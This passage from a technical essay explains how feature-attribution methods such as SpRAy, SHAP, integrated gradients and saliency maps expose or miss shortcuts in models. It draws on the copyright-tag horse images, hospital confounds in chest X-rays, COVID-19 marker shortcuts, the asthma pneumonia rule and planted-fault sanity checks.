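where *h_i* and *h_j* are two heat maps and σ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. With σ = 1, two maps at a distance of 0.5 have a similarity of 0.88, and two at a distance of 3 have one of 0.01.

SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's attribution maps for horse images. In one group, the maps highlighted the horse and rider, and in another, the hurdles. In the other two, they highlighted the copyright tag, with one group for upright pictures and one for wide ones, presumably because the tag sits in a different place in each. SpRAy compares maps position by position, so it may well fail to group examples of a shortcut that can appear anywhere in the image.

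SpRAy also revealed a fault in the deep network, which had until then seemed the sound one of the two models. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. Around aeroplanes this mostly produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed this when they earlier inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand.

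The method does not identify which groups are faulty. In the reproducibility study, the experimenters coloured half of the handwritten zeros red, and the maps separated neatly into one group where the model relied on colour and another where it relied on shape. A person still has to know that colour is the wrong reason. This was also an easy test, since the shortcut covered half the class. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy by plotting every map as a point in two dimensions, so that an engineer can look for odd groups by eye.

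Models trained without labels can have similar faults. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions, tested detectors on images in which annotators had marked the anomalous pixels. The marks let the researchers measure whether a detector's heat map fell on the actual defect instead of judging by eye. Every detector was sometimes right for the wrong reason, and the reasons differed between detectors. Combining several detectors reduced the problem and improved the results.

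*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) applies LRP-based explanations to unsupervised learning more broadly and describes such faults as widespread. They matter because many teams build classifiers on representations that someone else has trained. A team with clean data could inherit a shortcut this way and would see nothing in its own labels to make it look for one.

### Water quality predicted from the air

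In *AquaSense-ICS*, Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati (2026) examined the first release of their own tabular dataset for monitoring water systems. A random forest that graded the water as poor, good or very good matched the label on 99.8% of held-out rows. SHAP attributed 99.7% of the total importance to four sensors and their altered copies: air temperature (50%), dissolved solids (33%), the gas sensor (9%) and humidity (7%).

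Three of the four measure the air above the tank. A water engineer should wonder why air readings carry two thirds of the importance in a model of water quality. The reason was that the label came from a rule that applied thresholds to eight columns, all of them among the model's inputs. A single decision tree trained on those columns reproduced the label with 99.5% accuracy. This case differs slightly from that of the lender's collections column, which would be missing or invalid after deployment. The sensor readings would still be available, but the model would only repeat a rule its developers already had.

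The 99.7% is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 28 of the forest's inputs leaked the label. Eight were the columns that defined it, and the other 20 were altered copies of four of those columns. Any attribution method would therefore have assigned 100% of the importance to leaking columns. SHAP showed which of them mattered most, and the prominence of air temperature was a useful clue. But the labelling rule proves the leak, and anyone who knew the rule could have found the fault without SHAP.

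No repair was possible either. Dropping the 20 copies barely lowered the macro-F1 score (the F1 score averaged equally over the classes) from 0.996 to 0.987, and dropping the eight original columns too would have left the model with no inputs.

SHAP did not reveal another serious problem in the same data. The sensors took a reading every second or two, so a random split put nearly identical rows in the training and test sets. On the current release, a forest with the eight columns scored 0.976 on a random split but 0.341 when Neji and colleagues trained it on earlier readings and tested it on later ones. A ranking of columns can hardly expose this, because the problem is how the rows were divided. Neji and colleagues then moved to detecting simulated cyberattacks, a task whose labels do not depend on the inputs, and none of their models beat a constant answer of "normal".

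### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

For chest X-rays, the first evidence came from tests at other hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The table gives each model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks images with pneumonia above those without.

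| Test images | Trained on Mount Sinai | Trained on NIH | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.695 | 0.805 |
| NIH | 0.717 | 0.750 | 0.733 |
| Both pooled | 0.862 | 0.773 | 0.931 |
| Indiana | 0.756 | 0.725 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals scored very well on the pooled test set, but within either hospital it did about as well as the model trained on that hospital alone. Most of the pooled score must come from comparisons between hospitals, where just recognising a Mount Sinai image helps. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The 0.815 in Indiana is a more realistic estimate of the model's ability, although it rests on only 39 cases of pneumonia. Zech and colleagues also found support for this reading when they artificially set the two hospitals' pneumonia rates.

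Heat maps provided supporting evidence. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network that correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its heat maps highlighted the corners of the image and the metal token that technicians place there to mark the patient's left or right side. Because these maps explain the hospital network, they show which cues the pneumonia model could have used, but not whether it used them. Erasing the token would not have helped much, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

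The researchers found one cue only by looking through the images themselves. The emergency department at Mount Sinai used scanners from a different manufacturer, and its images were stored with black and white inverted.

In 2020, many groups published networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model from the same kind of data. The 408 positive images came mostly from figures in journal articles, and the 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH, so any feature that identified an image's source also identified its label. The University of Washington's computer science school reported that the team suspected a shortcut from the start for this reason (Allen School, 2021).

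The model lost half of its predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Simpler models had the same problem, so excessive complexity was not the cause. The gap also remained when the researchers counted an external image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it. Models trained on a second dataset, whose images all came from one region of Spain, did just as poorly on images from elsewhere.

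The researchers turned to explanations only after that. They used expected gradients, which average integrated gradients over many baseline images. The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and vice versa. The networks changed the opacity of the lungs, a genuine sign of the disease, but also changed the markers and the image borders.

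The explanations were still useful after the model failed the external test, because the test could not identify which cues the model had used. The test could also miss some cues, such as patients' positions, which differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets. A model could therefore use position as a shortcut and score higher for it at the new hospital too. An engineer who relied on the external score alone would have mistaken that gain for medical skill. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the performance.

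### Confirming a shortcut by changing the input

A highlighted marker is only a suspicion. The COVID-19 study provides a good example of how to test one:

1. Name the feature. Here it was the marker that shows which side of the patient is which.
2. Explain from outside knowledge why the model should not use it. Hospitals differ in the style of their markers, and the style has nothing to do with disease.
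3. Change that feature alone, after predicting the direction of the effect. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. In other words, the model divided the odds by about 280 in the first case and multiplied them by about a million in the second.
4. Make arbitrary changes of the same size for comparison. The researchers swapped 1,000 random patches in each image. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more.
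5. Repeat the test on more images. One pair shows that the marker can have a huge effect, but an engineer also needs to know how often it changes a diagnosis.

The fourth step matters because any edit makes an image look a little unnatural, and a network may react to that alone. In the horse example, the deep network served as a partial control because erasing the tag barely changed its prediction. In COVID-positive images, the patient's shoulders tend to be in the top corners. DeGrave and colleagues also moved the shoulders there in a negative image, and the log odds of COVID-19 rose by 6.57, again more than with all but four of 1,000 random patches.

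With tabular data, the engineer can test a suspect column by shuffling it or retraining without it, as when checking for overfitting. The retrained model may score just as well, though, because another column contains the same information, as the altered copies did in the water data.

The procedure depends on a feature that someone can name and change. A tag or a temperature column qualifies, but the overall sharpness of an image has no location for a heat map to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for such shortcuts without explaining the diagnostic model. The researchers took networks that each detect one image property and checked whether they could separate positive from negative X-rays in COVID-19 collections. They found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in the public collection COVIDx, but neither in three collections that medical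 professionals had curated. This method shows that the data contain a shortcut, but the engineer must still test whether a given model has learned it.

### Asthma as a protective factor

Sometimes no one can carry out the decisive intervention. Caruana and colleagues described a case in 2015 in which researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk of dying, so that hospitals could treat them as outpatients. A neural network was accurate on the test data, but a rule-based model the team had trained on the same patients included the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk.

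The rule described the data correctly. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) explains that hospitals considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. More of them survived as a result, and a model that sent them home would have denied them the treatment that saved them. The team inferred that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern and did not use the network.

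The team found this fault without an attribution method, because one of the models was readable by design and its readers knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. Nobody could confirm the fault by withholding treatment from asthmatics to see how many died. A corrected model would not score better on the existing records either, because those records describe patients who received the extra care.

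Later work used generalised additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature, and sometimes from pairs of features. A doctor can read each contribution as a graph, and developers can edit one without retraining the rest. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) reports that in one such model, a history of chest pain or heart disease also lowered the predicted risk. The same model could suit a health insurer forecasting outcomes under normal care but be wrong for deciding who needs that care.

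### Why the successes give no detection rate

These cases prove that explanations can expose serious faults, but not how often they do, because researchers seldom publish inspections that found nothing. Suppose 1,000 teams inspect their models and 100 of the models contain a shortcut. The tool might find 90 of the shortcuts or only 9. If five teams publish a striking example in either case, readers cannot tell from those five papers how many shortcuts the tool missed.

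Published cases probably also favour shortcuts that are easy to find. The copyright tag appeared on a fifth of the horse pictures, so someone who opened ten at random had an 89% chance of seeing it at least once, a much higher chance than for the rare "movie" sentences. Janizek, one of the researchers in the COVID-19 study, told the Allen School that a model can seem to behave well on a few X-rays and that its problems become clear only across many.

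Even the successful inspections missed faults that were later found by other means, such as the blue padding around the aeroplanes, and nobody knows how many remain. Caruana likewise worried that the neural network trained on the pneumonia data might have learned other bad patterns that the rule-based model had not. False alarms are even harder to count from case studies, because suspicious heat maps that turn out to be harmless are rarely published. To estimate how often inspections miss faults or raise false alarms, experimenters need models with planted faults and sound models for comparison.

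## How Shapley attributions can mislead

Even exact SHAP values can lead an engineer to suspect the wrong feature or overlook the right one. Several of the causes are simple enough to derive by hand, and they help explain why an inspection might miss a fault or raise a false alarm. Most can be corrected, but usually only with more computation or more knowledge of the data.

### Two ways to remove a feature

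SHAP software usually fills in absent features from the background data whether or not the resulting combination makes sense, which is known as the interventional method. The conditional method, which some papers call observational, draws them only from cases that match the known values. For a group of known features *S* and the remaining features *S̄*, the two versions of the expected prediction are

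$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

They give different results when features are correlated. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a model that returns its first input and ignores its second, which is an exact copy of the first. Suppose the lender's table has a yes/no flag for the suspect broker and another for the office that handles all of that broker's loans and no others. The model uses only the broker flag, and both flags are "yes" for half of the loans. The calculation for one of those loans is as follows.

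| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Broker flag | 1 | 1 |
| Office flag | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to broker flag | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Credit to office flag | 0 | 0.25 |

Under the conditional method, the office flag gets half the credit because anyone who knows the office also knows the broker. Blanking out that column would change no prediction, so an engineer who took the credit to mean that the model used the office would be wrong. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional method is the right one for explaining a model, because it measures how changing an input affects the output.

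But to get its numbers, the interventional method runs the model on loans that have one flag and not the other, and no such loans exist. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object that a model has learned little about such inputs, yet its output there affects the scores. In this example it affects them a great deal. Take any model that returns 1 for real loans with both flags and 0 for those with neither. For a loan with both, the interventional credit to the broker flag works out as

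$$\phi_{\text{broker}}=0.25+0.25\,\bigl[f(1,0)-f(0,1)\bigr]$$

where the first input is the broker flag. The credit is 0.5 if the model reads only the broker, 0 if it reads only the office, and 0.25 if it requires both. These three models make the same prediction for every real loan. The difference between them is worth knowing if the broker might move to another office one day. If the model's output on impossible loans is just an accident of training, the scores partly reflect that accident. Kumar and colleagues also point out that someone can deliberately build a model whose attributions look harmless.

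The conditional method has its own problem with duplicate columns. In the first worked example of Shapley values, the applicant's debt received 0.15 and the broker code 0.25. Suppose the table also contains the broker's name, which carries the same information as the code. Under Kumar and colleagues' formulas for a redundant feature, debt now receives 0.167 and the code and the name receive 0.117 each. Debt now ranks first, although every prediction is unchanged. The engineer can score the duplicates as one feature, but it is less obvious how to handle columns that only partly overlap.

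Conditioning also takes a lot of computation because it requires a model of how the features depend on each other for every possible group of known features, so software has to approximate it. The original tree algorithm does this with little computation by using its counts of training rows, but unlike a full conditional method, it cannot credit a feature that appears in none of the trees.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, defend both methods in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They argue that the interventional method describes the model and the conditional method describes the data, so the choice depends on what the user wants to know. In one test, they trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. The interventional method gave no credit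 to body mass index, which was not an input, but the conditional method did because body mass index is correlated with the inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest using the conditional method to check whether a model relies on proxies for a sensitive feature that its developers left out, although they note that an ordinary correlation analysis can do this too.

They also ran a test for each purpose. For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the LendingClub platform and replaced each applicant's features with average values, starting with the highest SHAP values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional SHAP value equals the feature's weight times its distance from the average. Replacing the feature with its average removes that contribution. For the second,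 they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model on it. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because a sparse model tends to give weight to only one gene in a correlated group.

An engineer looking for faults usually wants to know what this particular model uses, and that is a reason to prefer the interventional method. Chen and colleagues say the same of most uses of explanations. But *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice of method a source of controversy.

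### Interactions that cancel

A feature can receive a score of zero even though the model uses it. Suppose the loan model predicts 0.30 with neither feature known, 0.20 with only debt known, 0.40 with only the broker code known and 0.50 with both. Debt lowers the prediction by 0.10 if it is added first and raises it by 0.10 if it is added after the broker code. Its score is the average of the two, which is zero, so the broker code receives the whole 0.20 difference between 0.30 and 0.50.

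Replacing the applicant's debt with background values, while keeping the broker code, would lower the prediction from 0.50 to 0.40. An engineer might still conclude that debt played no part in this decision. If the feature were a leaked column instead of debt, the same mistake would lead the engineer to miss the leak.

SHAP interaction values can reveal the cancellation. They split each feature's score into a main effect and a share of its interaction with every other feature. Here the interaction is 0.50 − 0.20 − 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.20, and each feature gets half, so debt has a main effect of −0.10 and an interaction share of +0.10. However, this method produces much more output. A model with 50 features has a 50-by-50 table for each loan instead of 50 numbers. Looking at the SHAP values of many loans is a quicker check, because the effects will rarely cancel exactly in all of them. Partial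 cancellation can still make a feature look less important than it is.

Kumar and colleagues describe a related problem in models that multiply independent features, each with an average of zero. The expected prediction stays at zero until every feature is known, so all features receive the same credit whatever their values. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. An engineer could not tell from these scores whether the extreme value of 10 was responsible for the prediction. In a model that only adds up separate effects, the Shapley value agrees well with what most people mean by importance.

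### First-mover bias in boosted trees

The engineer could have trained many other models of about equal accuracy, and their SHAP rankings may differ a lot when features are correlated.

Gradient boosting builds trees one after another and fits each to the errors left by the earlier trees. If five columns carry nearly the same information, the first tree needs only one of them, and which one it uses is close to arbitrary. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) propose that this choice reinforces itself because later trees slightly favour the column already used, so the credit concentrates on that column over hundreds of trees. The SHAP ranking therefore depends on which column the model came to favour, even though this hardly affects the predictions.

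Caraker and colleagues' two-step calculation doesn't really establish this mechanism. In it, the label is feature A plus noise, and feature B has a correlation of 0.9 with A. After a first boosting step on A with a learning rate of 0.1, the gain from a second step is 0.81 on A and 0.66 on B, so boosting picks A again. But A had the same relative advantage before the first step (1 against 0.81), because the label depends on A. If the label depends equally on A and B, the gain after a step on A is 0.73 on A and 0.75 on B, so boosting picks B next. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that boosting would alternate between the two in this case. They attribute the build-up in real models to other properties of boosted trees, such as threshold splits, multiple levels and the random choice of columns for each tree.

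The experiments are better evidence. Caraker and colleagues simulated 5,000 rows with 50 features in ten groups of five, where the features in a group contributed equally to the label. They measured stability as the average rank correlation between the importance rankings from 50 repeated runs. The usual workflow of training 30 models with different settings and explaining the best one had a stability of 0.972 when the features were uncorrelated and 0.952 when the correlation within groups was 0.95. In a separate test, they varied only the number of trees. The credit within a group became steadily more concentrated as they added trees to a single model, but not when they averaged over independently trained models with the same total number of trees.

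A single model with about 15,000 trees was the least stable of all, scoring 0.927 when the correlation between features was 0.95. Caraker and colleagues treat this as strong evidence for their mechanism, first-mover bias. However, the model was also the least stable with uncorrelated features (0.955), and its predictions were clearly worse, so first-mover bias can explain only part of the difference.

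The remedy is to train several models independently and average their SHAP values, so that the arbitrary choices cancel out. The simplest version retrains the same model 30 times with different random seeds. A more elaborate version, called DASH, trains 200 models with random settings, discards the inaccurate ones, and averages over a subset of models that use different features. The table shows how stable the rankings are.

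| Data | Best single model | Average over 30 seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Simulated, nonlinear, correlation 0.9 | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California housing | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

The breast cancer data are an extreme case, with 21 pairs of features correlated above 0.9, because the radius, perimeter and area of a cell nucleus are nearly the same measurement. On the housing data, the improvement was not statistically significant. Only the random seeds changed between runs on the real datasets, so the low figures for single models reflect arbitrary choices in training, not differences in the data.

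The danger for the lender's engineer is a leaked column with a near copy. The column might rank second and the copy fifteenth, so the engineer drops the column, retrains, and gets a model that relies on the copy. Another seed might have reversed the ranks. In the simulations, averaging over 30 seeds took 5.4 times as long as the usual workflow, while DASH took only 3.2 times as long because it computes SHAP values for fewer models. Both methods used held-out rows because training rows inflate the scores of memorised features.

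The averaged scores describe many models, but the lender will release only one. If that model relies heavily on the leaked column while most of the others draw on several features, the average will understate its reliance on that column. The engineer therefore needs the model's own scores to see which features it uses, and the spread of scores across models to see which features could substitute for one another. DASH reports this spread for each feature, relative to the feature's importance.

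Averaging can also give credit to the wrong feature. Caraker and colleagues simulated a label that depended on one feature and added a second feature that was only correlated with it. At a correlation of 0.9, the second feature received 6.8% of the credit in the best single model and 8.9% when DASH averaged the attributions. At 0.95, its share with DASH rose to 17.3%.

### What a score says about small changes

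Engineers often want to know whether a prediction would change if one feature were slightly different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP values cannot show this in general. The theorems apply to every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction on background data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

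The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously around the value in question and that some of the background data lie outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the model could be any member of a class rich enough to include models that combine the local behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

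Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the applicant and any score, some model in the class has both. An example with a single feature shows why. The applicant owes 50,000, and the background data consist of one person who owes 10,000 and one who owes 90,000. The SHAP value is then the model's prediction for the applicant minus the average prediction for the two background people.

| Model | Prediction at 50,000 | Prediction at 52,000 | Prediction at 10,000 and 90,000 | SHAP value of debt |
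|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Locally steep | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Locally flat | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Debt gets a Shapley score of zero in the steep model, where a small increase in debt changes the output sharply, but 0.30 in the locally flat model, where the same increase changes nothing. The scores depend on the models' outputs at debts of 10,000 and 90,000, far from the case being explained.

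The main theorem turns this into a statement about tests. Suppose an engineer uses some rule based on the SHAP values to decide whether a model is sensitive to small changes in a feature. Let sensitivity be the rule's chance of flagging a model that is, and specificity its chance of passing a model that is not, each for the least favourable model in the class. Then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

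If a rule based on Shapley scores is guaranteed to flag 80% of the sensitive models, it can't be guaranteed to pass more than 20% of the others. Flagging 80% of models at random would do just as well.

Even the sign of a score is unreliable. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. For a person with *x* = 1, the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the SHAP value is +2. This person might think that raising *x* further would help, but it would lower the output, which is already at its maximum.

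The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained models might be better behaved, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. For a simple family of random curves, they proved that the sign of the score contradicts the slope for at least a quarter of the curves. They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was near chance on images.

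These results are less damaging for some kinds of debugging. Bilodeau and colleagues call a feature spurious if small changes to it affect the output, but an engineer checking whether a model relies on a copyright tag wants to know what happens when the whole tag disappears. The first assumption also excludes yes/no features such as the broker flag. A zero score for such a feature can still mislead, because interactions can cancel.

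The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to ask the model directly. The engineer changes the feature to randomly chosen values within the range of interest, runs the model each time and flags the feature if the output moves by at least a set amount. This never flags a feature that has no effect. For a single feature, the chance of catching one that matters is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

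where *n* is the number of queries, ε the smallest change in output that matters, δ the width of the range and *L* the fastest rate at which the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five queries are enough for a 92% chance. The number grows exponentially with the number of features that the engineer varies together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%.

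That is still feasible for many models, but the guarantee requires a known limit on how fast the output can change. Tree models have no such limit because their predictions jump at each split. The engineer must also choose which features to test, and SHAP values may still help suggest candidates.

### Irrelevant features that receive credit

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, judge Shapley values by a logical standard. They call a set of feature values sufficient if fixing those values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features are. A feature is irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set, meaning one from which no value can be dropped without losing the guarantee. In one of their examples, a decision tree has four yes/no features. For the case they examine, the last three features are sufficient together and no smaller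 set is, so the first feature is irrelevant.

A feature that is irrelevant in this sense can still affect predictions for other applicants, unlike the office flag, which the model never used for anyone. Suppose a loan model predicts 0.40 for every existing customer. For new customers, it predicts 0.50 if they came through the broker and 0.10 if they did not. All four combinations of customer status and broker use are equally common. For an existing customer who came through the broker, customer status alone guarantees the prediction of 0.40, so the broker is irrelevant.

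The expected prediction is 0.35 with neither feature known, 0.40 with only customer status known, 0.45 with only the broker known and 0.40 with both. Customer status contributes +0.05 if it comes first and −0.05 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is zero. The broker contributes +0.10 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is 0.05, the whole difference from the 0.35 baseline. An engineer would blame the broker code for this prediction, although changing it would make no difference to this customer, while changing customer status would move the prediction to 0.50.

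Interventional and conditional removal give the same answer here because the two features are independent, so choosing between them doesn't help. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes several such failures, including this one, in which a relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one does not. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for yes/no functions with any number of inputs, an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. Neither result shows how often this happens in trained models, and the second paper leaves that question to further research.

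Before these papers appeared, Chen and colleagues replied to critics such as Kumar and colleagues that disagreement between two versions of SHAP is not a flaw if each answers a meaningful question. A similar defence works here. Shapley values explain why a prediction differs from the average, and someone who knew only that this applicant came through the broker would rightly expect a higher risk. The logical standard concerns what guarantees the prediction. A non-zero score can therefore be correct as an explanation of the difference from the average and still be a poor guide to which feature to change.

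The critics have since narrowed their claim. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) trace the problem to the expected prediction, which is the quantity SHAP divides among the features, rather than to the Shapley formula, and they propose dividing a different quantity. In the loan example, the engineer could instead divide the probability that the prediction stays at 0.40. This is 0.5 when neither feature is known, 1 once customer status is known, and still 0.5 if only the broker is known. Customer status therefore receives 0.5 and the broker nothing, as the logical standard requires. However, these scores no longer show whether a feature pushed the risk up or down, and computing them exactly is feasible only for some families of models. Létoffé and colleagues also suggest a simple change to the SHAP software that takes almost no extra time but removes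 only some of the known failures.

### Reading attributions as causes in the world

Janzing and colleagues describe a model's inputs as causes of its output, but they stress that this doesn't show what causes what outside the computer. The broker code in the first worked example had a SHAP value of 0.25. Sending the same applicant through another broker would lower the predicted risk but would not make the applicant more likely to repay. The pneumonia model had the same problem, since asthma lowered the predicted risk only because asthmatics received better care.

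A zero score can also mislead. Suppose a model predicts risk as 0.10 plus 0.01 for every thousand owed and does not use income. The interventional SHAP value of income is then zero. But if an extra 10,000 of income would lead an applicant to pay off 5,000 of debt, the predicted risk would fall by 0.05. An engineer who relied on the zero to check whether the model treats poorer applicants differently would reach the wrong conclusion.

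The causal misreading can also produce a false alarm. Suppose a thermometer's casing warms up and adds to the reading, and a second sensor measures the warmth of the casing. A good model of body temperature subtracts the second reading from the first. If the readings are 39.0 and 1.5, the model predicts 37.5. With background averages of 38.0 and 1.0, the SHAP values are +1.0 for the thermometer and −0.5 for the casing sensor. Because the casing has no connection with fever, an engineer might mistake the sensor's reading for a shortcut and remove it from the model, which would make the model worse. Statisticians have known about such features, which they call suppressors, since the 1940s. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues more generally that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context.

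Some variants of the Shapley value take that context into account. Asymmetric Shapley values average only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead calculates how the prediction would respond if a change in one feature also changed the features it affects, and splits the result into direct and indirect parts. In the income example, the direct part is zero because the whole effect passes through debt.

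Both variants require the engineer to state, at least roughly, which features affect which, because the model and its training data do not supply this information. Kumar and colleagues consider this dependence on prior knowledge a serious limitation. If the engineer wrongly assumed that debt determines income, the indirect effect of income would disappear from the explanation.

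## Detection tests on models with planted faults

Experimenters test how well explanations reveal faults by planting known ones. They alter the training data or the model, for example by pasting a tag onto every picture of one class. They then check that the trained model relies on the tag, because a model may ignore a planted feature if it can predict the class without it. After confirming this, they compute explanations and compare them with the known fault.

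### Models with random weights

The crudest planted fault destroys what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, and recomputed the saliency maps after each step. A map that stays the same does not depend on the replaced weights, so it cannot help anyone debug them.

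When layers of the network were randomized, the maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which draws a coarse map from the gradients at the last convolutional layer. The maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, did not change however many layers were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a model.

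For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero almost at once, but the outline of a bird stayed visible in the map. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the image remains visible whatever the network does. For example, with a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero. An engineer who judged the map by eye could accept it even though the network had no learned knowledge.

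In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on them. The networks overfit completely, and their accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. For handwritten digits, the integrated gradients maps still traced the shape of the digit, and an analyst could easily have mistaken them for maps from a working model.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of such a test depends on the images, so failing it does not always mean the method is unreliable. If a picture contains only one object, a good map and a bad one may highlight the same thing. When pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the right object and passed.

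*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the concern to methods that read a model's internal activations. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of tests. The paper describes a similar demonstration with 300 film-review sentences and a BERT language model whose weights were random. Many internal components correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. A simple classifier could also predict sentiment from the activations with some success, because even random weights preserve some information about which words a sentence contains.

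Correcting for multiple tests removes the weak correlations, but not effects that clearly beat chance and would be just as large in a random network. To rule those out, the paper recommends repeating the analysis on randomised copies of the model. If training made no difference to the effect, the trained model would have a 1 in 21 chance of showing a larger effect than all of 20 random copies, so beating all 20 corresponds to a p-value of 0.048. This needs no retraining, but it is a weak test, because a result can be specific to the trained model without indicating whether the model has a fault.

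A network with random weights also makes obviously bad predictions, and Idahl and colleagues point out that ordinary accuracy monitoring would catch it.

### Four bugs in image classifiers

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested feature attributions on four bugs, mostly with a network that tells birds from dogs.

| Bug | How the researchers planted it | What the attributions showed |
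|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Placed all birds on a sky background and all dogs in a bamboo forest | They highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels | Flipped 10% of the training labels | An image's map looked much the same whether its label was right or wrong |
| Lost weights | Reset the layers of a network one after another, from the top | Guided backpropagation and similar methods missed the change in the upper layers |
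| Wrong kind of input | Gave pictures of clothes to models trained on digits, animals or general photographs | Maps often looked normal, but the ranking of the pixels was unrelated to the correct one |

To verify that the network used the shortcut, the researchers tested it on empty backgrounds, which it classified with 97% accuracy. They then compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that put all the importance on the background. They scored each map with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values from a sample of feature groups, scored 0.58, LIME 0.59 and integrated gradients 0.70.

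The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the choice of ideal map. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, scored only 0.075 against the first map. Against a second map, VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98, and KernelSHAP lowest, at 0.78. The second map weighted the background by the method's own attributions for the empty background, so it tested a method's consistency more than its correctness.

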